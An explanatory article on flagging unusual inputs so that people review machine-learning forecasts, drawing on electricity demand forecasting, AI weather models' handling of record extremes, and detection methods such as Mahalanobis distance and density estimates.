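# Flagging unusual inputs so that people review a machine-learning forecast before it is used

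## What does it mean to flag an input for human review?

A learned forecaster is a model fitted to past data to predict a quantity or event that is not yet known. Electricity companies use such models to predict tomorrow's demand, and hospitals use them to predict next week's admissions. The model returns a forecast even for days unlike any in its training data, and some of those forecasts are badly wrong. One remedy is a separate check, called a detector, that scores each case and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. A flag means that a person should review that forecast before anyone uses it.

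*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on models that can decline to answer back to 1970. Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* identified unfamiliar inputs as an important source of error once a network is in routine use.

### One forecast from start to finish

Suppose a company uses one learned model to forecast the next day's hourly electricity demand in 1,000 districts. The model produces 24,000 forecasts a day. If a careful person needed three minutes per district, reading them all would take 50 hours.

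Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025) warn in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* that forecasting for every local supply point on a power grid could produce more forecasts than people can manage. They worked with MISO, which runs the grid across 15 US states and whose control-room staff already adjust forecasts by hand. MISO's territory has 37 utility zones, and one of them alone contains more than 100 supply points. The French utility EDF has the same problem with its forecasts of power production. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores each of EDF's day-ahead forecasts and emails only the highest-ranked cases to experts.

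At noon on a Tuesday in January, the model receives the input for one of the 1,000 districts, a hill town. The input consists of the next day's forecast temperatures, the day of the week, the time of year and the town's demand over the past two weeks. The model turns these into 24 hourly values, with a peak of 62 megawatts (MW) at 8 a.m. The detector gives the case a score of 0.93, which is above the company's threshold of 0.90, so the forecast goes to a reviewer along with 29 others. The remaining 970 go straight to the people who buy the power. Coverage, the share of forecasts that the company uses without review, is 97% that day.

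The reviewer can accept the forecast, change it or replace it. *Large Language Model-Empowered Interactive Load Forecasting* (2025) lists common ways of changing one: typing over single values, scaling a stretch of hours, or scaling only where predicted demand or an outside variable such as temperature passes a limit. To replace the forecast, the reviewer uses a fallback, such as a physical model, a simple rule or their own estimate. The hill town's reviewer notices that tomorrow morning would be the coldest on record there and raises the forecast for 6 to 10 a.m. by 8%, which lifts the peak to about 67 MW.

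Later the meters report the true peak, 66 MW. The model's forecast was 6% too low and the reviewer's 1.5% too high. Whether the flag was right depends on how large an error the company can live with. Hendrickx and colleagues build this into their definition: the check should reject a prediction that departs from the true relation by more than a tolerance ε, and for quantities ε is above zero because small errors do little harm. For the company, with ŷ as the model's forecast and y as the true value, a forecast is bad when

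|y − ŷ| / y > ε.

With ε at 5%, the hill town's forecast was bad, so the flag was correct. If the true peak had been 63 MW, the flag would have been a false alarm, which is a flag on a forecast good enough to use. A bad forecast among the 970 unflagged ones is a miss. To count false alarms and misses, the company has to keep the model's original number, because the released one no longer shows how wrong the model was.

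Replacing a forecast also carries a risk, as the Texas grid operator ERCOT found in December 2022. S&P Global (2023) reports that a software upgrade had made ERCOT's main forecasts count the effect of holidays twice, and that officials noticed this days before a severe winter storm. The vendor understands that ERCOT then relied on other forecasts. An ERCOT forecaster later concluded that the backup system's errors were larger than the main models' would have been.

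### Why the check comes before the truth

Actual demand would show which forecasts are bad, but it is known only after the power has been bought. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, must publish its day-ahead demand forecast by 1 p.m., and the winter peak comes between 7 and 9 the next morning. According to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), schools announce snow closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., so some of the facts that would explain an error also become available only after the deadline.

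Average past accuracy does not show which forecasts will be far off. Alison Silverstein, a consultant and former regulatory official, told S&P Global that "what matters is not the mean but the misses". PJM's forecasts of the daily peak in January 2026 were off by 1.87% on average, but by 7.65% on the worst day (Smith and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*).

A bad forecast is hard to spot because it has the same format as a good one, with 24 plausible values and a morning and an evening peak. It may even look more ordinary than it should. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on images and text that differed more and more from the training data. The predictions drifted towards a constant, close to the best single guess someone could make without seeing the input. The researchers' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs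 produce weaker signals in the network's later layers, so fixed constants dominate the result. For a model that minimises squared error, the best blind guess is the training average. If a demand model behaved this way, a record cold morning would push its forecast towards average demand, which would not look unusual to someone checking it.

That last step is an extrapolation, since the experiments did not include demand forecasting and the effect did not occur for some inputs, such as those an attacker had altered. Networks that Kang and colleagues trained to output a spread as well as a value gave a wider spread on unfamiliar inputs, which a model that returns only a single number cannot do.

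### Four kinds of difficult case

People often use "unusual" for four different situations, and a reviewer is not equally useful in all of them.

A rare event is a condition that seldom occurs, such as the evening of a World Cup final. *ElecLoad* (2026) lists major sporting events, extreme weather and events on the grid itself among the things that shift demand from its regular pattern. Forecasts for rare events can still be accurate. During the December 2022 storm, New England's operator got its peak forecast almost exactly right. Its spokesman could not name a definite reason but suggested that temperatures there were closer to normal, so the software had more past data to draw on. A reviewer helps when the training data contain few similar cases and the reviewer can find out what happened last time, and otherwise the flag is a false alarm.

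An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which the forecaster was trained. The same storm supplied a clear example further south and west. On 23 December, the Friday before a holiday weekend, the temperature in parts of PJM's territory fell 29°F in 12 hours, against a previous record of 22°F. MISO searched its history and found no December day close to the temperatures it expected. Its demand peaked at 105,916 MW, against a forecast of 100,033 MW. The unusual cold was already in the weather forecast, so a detector could have flagged it the day before. A reviewer can help in such a case by reasoning from January cold spells or from a neighbouring region, though with little evidence.

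An input can be wrong even when real conditions are normal. Suppose the hill town's thermometer sticks at 15°C in January. Review is most useful in cases like this, because someone can correct the reading and run the model again without having to make any judgement about demand. But a wrong temperature that lies within the usual range looks like any other, and a reviewer will catch it only by comparing it with a second source. In August 2020 a Californian electricity supplier, EBCE, found its machine-learning forecasts unusually far off on two days of rotating power cuts. EBCE's *Better forecasting leads to lower costs, greater reliability* attributes this to a large error in the weather forecast that went into the model.

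The last kind of case is inherently unpredictable. For example, a small district might have one steelworks, whose furnace draws 20 MW whenever an order comes in. The inputs are ordinary and the model was trained on thousands of similar days, but demand on those days varied widely. Small areas are prone to this because they have few customers to average over; Triebe and colleagues note that accuracy drops steeply for loads below 1 MW. A reviewer with the same information can only guess, so the company does better to attach a wide range to the forecast and hold power in reserve.

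### Chance and lack of data

The steelworks example illustrates a standard distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and remains however much the forecaster learns, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge and shrinks when the missing information arrives. The uncertainty about the furnace is mostly aleatoric, and the uncertainty about the cold morning in the hill town is mostly epistemic.

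*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) stresses that the distinction between aleatoric uncertainty (chance) and epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge) is not absolute, and that a change of setting can turn one into the other. For example, if a reviewer phones a steelworks and gets tomorrow's schedule, a schedule that seemed random becomes known. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two terms have so many meanings that they cause confusion, and proposes deriving measures of uncertainty from the decision at hand. In flagging, that decision is whether to use a reviewer's time, which depends on whether the reviewer has, or can get before the deadline, information that the model lacks.

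### When the inputs change and when the link changes

The four kinds describe single cases. Conditions can also change for weeks or for good, in two ways that matter very differently to a detector. Write x for the inputs and y for demand. The probability of seeing a given pair is

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x),

where P(x) describes how often each input occurs and P(y | x) describes what demand follows from it. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same: winters get colder, but people heat their homes as they always did at a given temperature. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, and the same weather on the same weekday leads to different demand. The literature has other names for the pair. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) gives "virtual drift" for the change in inputs and "real drift" for the change in the link.

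The pandemic produced concept shift on a national scale. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) compares 20 March 2019 with the same date in 2020, both weekdays with similar weather. Demand had two pronounced peaks in 2019 but was nearly flat in 2020, with a small rise in the early evening. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) report in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* that the usual type of model's error rose from around 1% to around 5% in the first weeks of lockdown, and that experts had to correct its forecasts.

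A check on inputs alone cannot detect a change of this kind. Its score s(x) depends only on x, so two days with identical inputs get identical scores, even if people use their ovens and offices differently on those days. If P(x) has not changed, the distribution of scores has not changed either, and the detector keeps raising flags at the same rate while forecast errors increase. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) state formally in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that, without true values, a method can detect a change in the inputs, or in both the inputs and their link to the true values, but never a change in that link alone.

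Waiting for true values works, but it delays detection. In an experiment in *What Changed?* (2026), a method that used true values detected a changed link after 1,300 samples. When the true values arrived 1,000 samples late, detection took 2,300 samples, and when they arrived 2,000 late, it took 3,300. These delays did not slow the detection of changed inputs.

In practice, a detector can do slightly better than the formula implies, because many demand models take recent demand as an input. The French model used the previous day's demand and the previous week's. Both were still normal on the first morning of changed behaviour, but a day later the previous day's demand was already low, and a detector could have picked that up. For the first day, the company needs a separate rule, such as sending all 1,000 districts to review when the government orders closures.

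Whether an event counts as concept shift depends on which inputs the model has. Snow closures are a small, recurring example. ERCOT's *Post Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026) cites school and business closures, along with cloud cover that kept some areas warmer than expected, as the reasons Texas used less power than forecast in January 2026. If a model receives only temperature and calendar data, a school closure changes the relationship between its inputs and demand. If the model also receives a list of closures, the same event becomes an unusual input, which a detector can score. PJM would like to account for closures better but has no common source or format for collecting them.

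Another decade of data from ordinary French weekdays would not have helped with the lockdown, because it would not have shown how demand changes when a country stays at home. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) treats this as a separate category of uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge but shrinks only with data from a different source. Obst and colleagues found such a source in Italy, which had locked down about a week before France, and used Italian demand to adjust the French model in advance.

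### How this differs from anomaly detection

Anomaly detection looks for data points that differ markedly from the rest, often because those points are what people want to find, such as a fraudulent payment or a failing turbine. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that an anomaly may come from a sparse region of the training data rather than from a change in the world. In forecast review, the company wants to find large errors, and an unusual input is only a clue that the forecast may contain one.

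Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show that an unusual input can be a poor guide to whether a prediction is wrong. They took an image classifier that was right on 93.7% of its ordinary test images and brightened the images. At a moderate setting, it was still right on 80.4%. A detector that rejected every brightened image would have discarded about four correct predictions for each mistake it caught. It would also have missed the classifier's mistakes on about 6% of the ordinary images, because nothing about those images was new. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a detector by the wrong predictions it stops.

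EDF's system is closer to anomaly detection. It compares each day's production forecast with about three years of history and ranks highest the daily profiles that deviate most, which suits a search for data faults and operational irregularities. It would be less suited to finding forecast errors, because it would rank a correct forecast of an unusual day high and a wrong forecast with a familiar shape low. A model with no information about the lockdown would have made the second kind of forecast on the first morning, predicting the demand curve of a normal March weekday.

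## Which unusual conditions do learned forecasters handle badly?

A record cold morning in the hill town would be new to a model trained on that town alone, but it might not be new to one trained on the whole country, because a colder town may have had many such mornings. Much of the evidence about failures depends on whether a condition is new to one place or to all of the training data. The best evidence comes from weather forecasting, where researchers can compare millions of past forecasts with what then happened.

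An AI weather model uses the current state of the global atmosphere to predict its state a few hours later, then repeats this step to forecast days ahead. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Physics-based models instead solve equations of atmospheric motion, which apply to storms of any strength.

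### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a model can learn about the strongest cyclones from weaker ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data. The researchers prepared five versions of the 1979–2015 training data for FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, in hectopascals (hPa), which falls as the storm intensifies. A pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics corresponds roughly to a Category 3 to 5 hurricane.

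| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A quarter of the samples, none with a strong cyclone | About as good as with the full data |
| No strong cyclones | All samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also a quarter | Far too weak |
| None in the western Pacific | Such samples in that basin only | Some skill on storms in that basin |
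| None in the North Atlantic | Such samples in that basin only | Some skill on storms in that basin |

They trained five copies of the model on each version of the data, starting from different random weights, for 25 models in total. They tested on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which was their stand-in for Category 5. Using 51 slightly different starting states per storm, they made 5,100 forecasts for each of the first three versions.

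Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 mph in 24 hours in 2023. When the model was trained on the full data or on data with random removals, almost all of the 255 forecasts for Lee reached Category 5 pressure, about a day late. When strong cyclones were left out of training, every forecast had Lee weakening at first, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Anyone reading those forecasts would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in them indicated an error. The five copies of the model also agreed, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem.

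The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast started a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the model trained without strong cyclones strengthened the storm for about a day, then barely strengthened it further. When the forecast started a day after that point, the model weakened the storm towards intensities found in its training data. A detector that checked the starting pressure would not have flagged the earlier forecast, because the storm was still of ordinary strength when the forecast began and became unusually strong only later.

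The failure did not show up in overall accuracy. Average errors over the globe and over the tropics were similar whether the model was trained on the full data, on data with a random portion removed, or on data with strong cyclones removed. A Category 5 storm covers a small part of the map for a few days, so a large error in its intensity barely changes a global average. Errors on Category 1 and 2 storms were also similar. Even the predicted tracks of Category 5 storms were about as good, because large-scale winds steer a cyclone and those winds are not rare.

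Models trained on strong cyclones from other regions, but none from the western Pacific, still forecast Category 5 storms there much better than models trained on no strong cyclones at all. They forecast 3 of the 13 storms in that basin about as well as models trained on the full data. The North Atlantic results were similar. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs include information about location, so a model could have applied what it learned about strong storms only to the ocean where they occurred.

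Other storms in the training data helped only if they worked in the same way as the storm being forecast. The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many mid-latitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help. Mid-latitude storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water and have their strongest winds close to the centre. The same low pressure therefore comes with a different wind pattern. A check based only on pressure, over the whole globe, would have classed a Category 5 cyclone as familiar.

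Checking the forecasts against a physical law would not have revealed this failure either. In real cyclones, pressure and wind approximately balance above the lowest layer of air. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre, and did so about as badly when the model was trained on the full data as when strong cyclones were left out. The experiment covers one model and one kind of weather, and retraining larger models so many times would take far more computing. The researchers expect the result to hold for other AI weather models because they learn in the same basic way, but they have not shown this.

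Some evidence suggests that a different kind of model can produce events more extreme than those in its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, which generates artificial rainstorms for estimating flood risk. Even when trained without the most extreme storms, it generated many storms beyond the cut-off. This does not contradict the cyclone result, because producing a plausible extreme storm is easier than predicting on which day one will arrive.

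### Record rain in Dubai

Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about as much as it usually gets in a year and a half, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. The Chicago group of Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used the event in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025) to study whether models they had not trained could transfer what they had learned from one region to another. The rain, averaged over a 100 km square around the city, peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that square in the training data was 33 mm.

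GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, predicted a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi, another AI model, got the timing and place right but predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead, rising to 44 mm one day ahead.

The researchers say a model could predict such an event by extrapolation, which means learning from weaker events in the same place, or by translocation, which means learning from equally strong events of the same type elsewhere. Translocation fits Dubai better, because mid-latitude storms with as much rain or more had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere during the training period. The group also calculated which parts of the global input affected GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai, and these stretched from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. This evidence is indirect. The group judged a direct test, which would require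 removing the similar storms and retraining GraphCast, too expensive.

The University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth publicised the follow-up in October 2026, in *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review from November 2026, reports that the 2026 version of the study also covers ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, and that AIFS forecast the Dubai rain too.

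The preprint also covers the five heaviest rainfalls from mid-latitude storms in 2020 to 2023, which peaked at about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. All five were within the range of the training data, which included a comparable storm with 126 mm. GraphCast's five-day forecasts for them still peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. In Florida in December 2023, for example, about 90 mm fell and the forecast was below 60 mm.

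Part of the reason is that neural networks learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail, a tendency known as spectral bias. Training also rewards smoother forecasts, because a model that puts a small, intense patch of rain slightly in the wrong place is penalized both where it forecast the rain and where the rain fell. Sun and colleagues attribute FuXi's low five-day rain forecast for Dubai largely to this smoothing, since its one-day forecast of the same rain was far higher.

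A detector based on local history would have ranked these cases badly, sending GraphCast's good forecast for Dubai to a reviewer ahead of many worse ones. Wind and humidity in Dubai were each high but had local precedents. Their combination, an exceptional flow of moisture from the south, had no precedent in that area, but it did elsewhere in the hemisphere.

### A dispute over record-breaking weather

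Individual storms can't show how AI models handle unprecedented weather in general. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger test. For every patch of land on a 0.25-degree grid, excluding Antarctica, the researchers found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind for each calendar month over 1979–2017. They then identified every time the weather passed one of these limits in 2020, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of separate events is much smaller, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring patches.

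The study compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models had smaller wind errors. On record-breaking events alone, HRES was better at almost all lead times, and its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days. Results for 2018 were similar.

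The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit. As the margin grew, HRES's error stayed nearly constant on cold records and rose much less than the AI models' errors on heat and wind records. The three AI models also tended to make errors on the same events. So if a company compares several models to find doubtful forecasts, agreement between models trained on the same data may mean little.

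### The forecaster's dilemma

Later critics accept many of these measurements but dispute what they mean, mainly because of how the cases were selected. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a test restricted to events that turned out extreme favours whichever method predicts extremes more often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

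Suppose, for example, that the old record is 31°C and that on each of 100 days, the best available information makes 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34°C equally likely for the next afternoon. The ideal forecast of the average is 30°C every day. Each temperature then occurs on 20 of the days.

| Days examined | Number of days | Average actual temperature | Average error of the ideal forecast, 30°C | Average error of always predicting 34°C |
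|---|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 100 | 30°C | 0 | 4°C too high |
| Days that broke the record | 40 | 33°C | 3°C too low | 1°C too high |
| Days that broke it by more than 2°C | 20 | 34°C | 4°C too low | 0 |

Even the ideal forecast looks worse as the selected days become more extreme. A forecaster who predicts 34°C every day looks perfect on the hottest days, despite being useless on the rest.

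GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi resemble the ideal forecaster in this respect. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimise absolute error, which favours the median, the middle of the possible outcomes. In the example, the average and the median are both 30°C. HRES simulates one possible future, which may be hotter or cooler than the average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's own set of physics-based forecasts in more than 80% of record-breaking cases. Selecting the hottest outcomes therefore favours HRES even over forecasts from the same centre.

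Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran a second test on cases in which GraphCast and HRES had both forecast a record, so that the selection no longer depended on the outcome. HRES was still better. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a coarser grid in *Beyond the record*, and their temperature results depended on which dataset they treated as the truth. All three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records two days ahead when compared with ERA5. But HRES had the smallest errors when the forecasts were compared with ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts.

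For wind, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on observed records, whichever dataset was used. But that comparison still selects cases by outcome, and the AI models did better against ERA5 on wind records that both kinds of model had forecast. The evidence that AI models have a weakness on wind is stronger than the evidence for temperature, but not conclusive.

The forecaster's dilemma does not undermine the cyclone experiment. The experiment compared versions of FourCastNet that differed only in their training data and tested them all on the same storms, so the choice of extreme cases cannot explain why one version did so much worse than another.

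The day before, a reviewer with the same information cannot tell which of the example's five temperatures will occur. Raising the forecast from 30 to 34°C would make it worse on 60 of the 100 days and no better on another 20. A forecast that gave a 40% chance of a record would be more useful. Biegert and colleagues examined how much information about such probabilities the single forecasts already contain. They converted each model's past forecasts into probabilities by the same statistical method and scored the results on all days, extreme or not. GraphCast and FuXi forecasts were the most informative in most settings, including at record thresholds. The conversion used the same data as the test, so the results show what the forecasts contain but not how well a correction would work on future weather.

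### Ensembles on record heat, cold and wind

An ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same quantity, so it gives probabilities directly. If 20 out of 50 members exceed the old record, the forecast probability of a record is 40%. Two studies from October 2026 used 2022 weather over land to compare AI models built to produce ensembles with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of a Google DeepMind model. They defined local monthly records from 1979 to 2021 and then raised the bar in steps. For heat, the threshold was

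u = r + k · s,

where r is the old record, s is the standard deviation of that month's highest temperature from year to year, and k is the "depth" beyond the record. Their main score adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome above that threshold:

score = ∫ (F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})² dz, for z from u upwards.

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and the second term is 1 if the actual temperature x was at most z and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. The score includes every day, so predicting records that do not happen raises a forecaster's score.

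Two days ahead, the four AI ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old heat record, and 55 to 62% better two standard deviations beyond it. Ten days ahead, they scored 2 to 10% better at the record and 26 to 46% better two standard deviations beyond it. For cold records, they scored 34 to 41% better two days ahead.

The AI ensembles' advantage on heat grows as the heat becomes more extreme, but this comes mostly from days without a record, so it does not necessarily contradict what Zhang and colleagues found. The physics-based ensemble gave the most extreme heat about eight times as much probability as its actual frequency justified, and the AI ensembles scored better by predicting less of it. Only 28 heat observations in the year were two standard deviations beyond a record. On those 28, WeatherNext 2 scored about 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble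 when the whole forecast was scored. The results are therefore much better evidence about false alarms for extreme heat than about the very worst heatwaves.

The learned models had more difficulty with wind. In two-day forecasts of winds at the old record, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were 16 to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble, while GenCast-mini was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts of winds two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse than the ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen was better than the ensemble at every lead time and every distance beyond the record that was tested.

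Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, and checked the forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis, with weather stations as a further check. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (a version of GenCast). Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble at predicting whether a record would be broken, and WeatherGen was 21% better. Between 39 and 45% of actual records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for WeatherGen.

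A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9 to 16%, about the same as the AI models', but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often. It is worth checking whether such a correction removes most of the misses with almost no extra effort before assigning reviewers to record heat.

The choice of reference data limits how far the two studies support each other. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched from ERA5 to the operational analysis, three of their four AI ensembles generally lost their advantage at the old heat record, though they mostly regained it at temperatures further above the record. WeatherNext 2, which both studies included, uses the operational analysis for part of its training and as its starting point. The evidence that it leads on record heat is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI ensembles in general do.

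How the ensemble is produced also matters. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) made 50-member ensembles from three models designed to give one forecast, by slightly altering the starting conditions. This narrowed but did not close the gap with ECMWF's ensemble and with an AI model trained to give probabilities. The ensembles also captured extreme temperatures better than extreme rain, which is consistent with GraphCast and FuXi smoothing out intense rain. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic AI models as well.

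### When people change their behaviour

Weather models have an advantage over demand models because the atmosphere obeys the same physics everywhere and in every year. People, however, can change how they respond to a given temperature overnight, as they did in the French lockdown of March 2020.

The French demand model did poorly in that lockdown because its training data contained no lockdown from any country, much as FourCastNet did poorly when its training data contained no strong tropical cyclones from any ocean. Data from elsewhere helped in both cases. Obst and colleagues improved the French forecasts by adding Italian demand data, and training on cyclones in one ocean helped FourCastNet forecast storms in another. The added data had to cover similar events, which meant demand from people under similar restrictions for the French model and tropical cyclones for FourCastNet.

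### Why rarity is a poor reason to flag

A rule that flagged every local record would create a lot of work for reviewers. Zhang and colleagues list 162,751 heat records for 2020, an average of about 445 a day, with more during large heatwaves. Reviewers could assess many neighbouring records together because they would belong to the same event, but many of the flagged cases would still be ones that a good ensemble forecasts well. The rule would also miss the first morning of the French lockdown and the heavy rain in Florida, which was within the range of the training data but which GraphCast still forecast more than a third too low.

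Rarity is a useful warning when the training data contain nothing comparable from any region. For the hill town's record cold morning, the company should therefore first check whether the training data include similar towns, with similar heating, that have already been through such cold. If they include many, the record alone is a weak reason to ask for a review. If the town heats with electricity and all the colder towns heat with gas, those towns' cold mornings help the model as little as mid-latitude storms helped FourCastNet, and the company should flag the forecast.

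## How can a detector tell that an input is unlike the training data?

The company with 1,000 districts can't ask someone to search the training data for similar towns before every cold morning, but a detector can make the comparison automatically. It summarises the inputs in the forecaster's training data and gives each new input a novelty score, which measures how far the input is from them. Detection methods differ mainly in how much detail the summary keeps.

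### Ranges and correlations

The simplest summary is a minimum and a maximum for each input. With inputs x₁ to x_p, the detector raises a flag if

x_j < min_j or x_j > max_j for at least one j,

which amounts to drawing a box around the training data. The hill town's record cold morning falls outside the box, and the flag can show the reviewer which input was out of range.

A box flags too many ordinary days when there are many inputs. If conditions have not changed, the chance that a new value is higher or lower than all n earlier ones is 2/(n + 1), which is 0.18% after three years of daily data. With 100 unrelated inputs, about 17% of ordinary days would fall outside the box. A single bad training record can instead make the box too wide. If the thermometer once wrongly reported 60°C, the box will not flag later readings as too high unless they exceed 60°C.

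The box also ignores combinations. When the hill town's thermometer sticks at 15°C in January, the reading passes, because 15°C is common in May. The Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here μ is the average training input and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

Take a hot city where air conditioning drives demand, and a model of its summer days with two inputs, the forecast temperature and the previous day's demand. The company standardises both, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and finds a correlation of 0.9. For two standardised inputs z₁ and z₂ with correlation r, the formula becomes

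D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²).

A very hot day after a day of very high demand, (+2, +2), scores (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 4.2. A very hot day after a day of very low demand, (+2, −2), scores (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80. If the inputs follow a bell curve, 99% of ordinary days score below 9.2, so only the second day gets a flag. Both days fall inside the box, because the training data contain values beyond +2 and −2 for each input.

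The two days are equally far from the average in a straight line. But heat and high demand go together, so the training days spread widely along one diagonal, with a standard deviation of 1.38, and very little along the other, where it is 0.32. The day at (+2, −2) is almost nine standard deviations from the average along the narrow diagonal. A reviewer might find a power cut the day before, a public holiday, a faulty meter, or a heatwave that arrived overnight.

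The Mahalanobis distance works best when the training data cluster around one centre. A city with both electric heating and air conditioning has high demand in cold and in hot weather, so a year of its days forms a U on a graph of demand against temperature. A mild day with fairly high demand would fall inside the U, close to the average of all days, and get a low score even though no training day resembled it.

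The method also needs a lot of data. Two weeks of hourly demand make 336 inputs, so the company would have to estimate 56,616 variances and covariances from three years of data, or only 1,095 days. In practice, it would first reduce the two weeks to a few figures, such as daily peaks.

### Density estimates

A density estimate can follow a U or any other shape. One common version places a small bell curve K over every training input and averages them:

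p(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ).

The detector flags an input when p(x) falls below a limit. The mild day inside the U lies far from every bell curve, so the detector flags it.

In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop used density as a measure of novelty to study whether a network's outputs became less reliable as its inputs became more novel. The test case was a network for monitoring pipelines that carry a mixture of oil, water and gas. *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) explains that learned models are appealing for such problems because physical equations for the system are often difficult or impossible to write down, while labelled data may be plentiful. Without those equations, the operator has no physical model to check the network against, which makes a novelty score more useful.

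Density becomes misleading when an input contains many variables. Suppose a model uses 100 unrelated, standardised variables that each follow a bell curve. An ordinary day differs a little from the average on many of them, so its squared distance from the average is about 100, give or take 14. A day with every variable exactly average has a squared distance of 0, and its density is e⁵⁰ (more than 10²¹) times that of an ordinary day. No real day looks like that, but software could produce such an input by filling in every value with its average after a data feed fails. A density detector would rate that input as more normal than any real day.

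Neural networks that learn the density of images have the same problem. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, small photographs of animals and vehicles, assign higher likelihood to SVHN, photographs of house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 itself. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), this happens particularly when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) shows that one kind of network would have this problem whatever parameter values it learned, and warns that likelihood alone cannot identify inputs like the training set. These studies didn't test demand data, but an unusually flat demand curve, like the one during the 2020 lockdowns, is simple in a similar sense.

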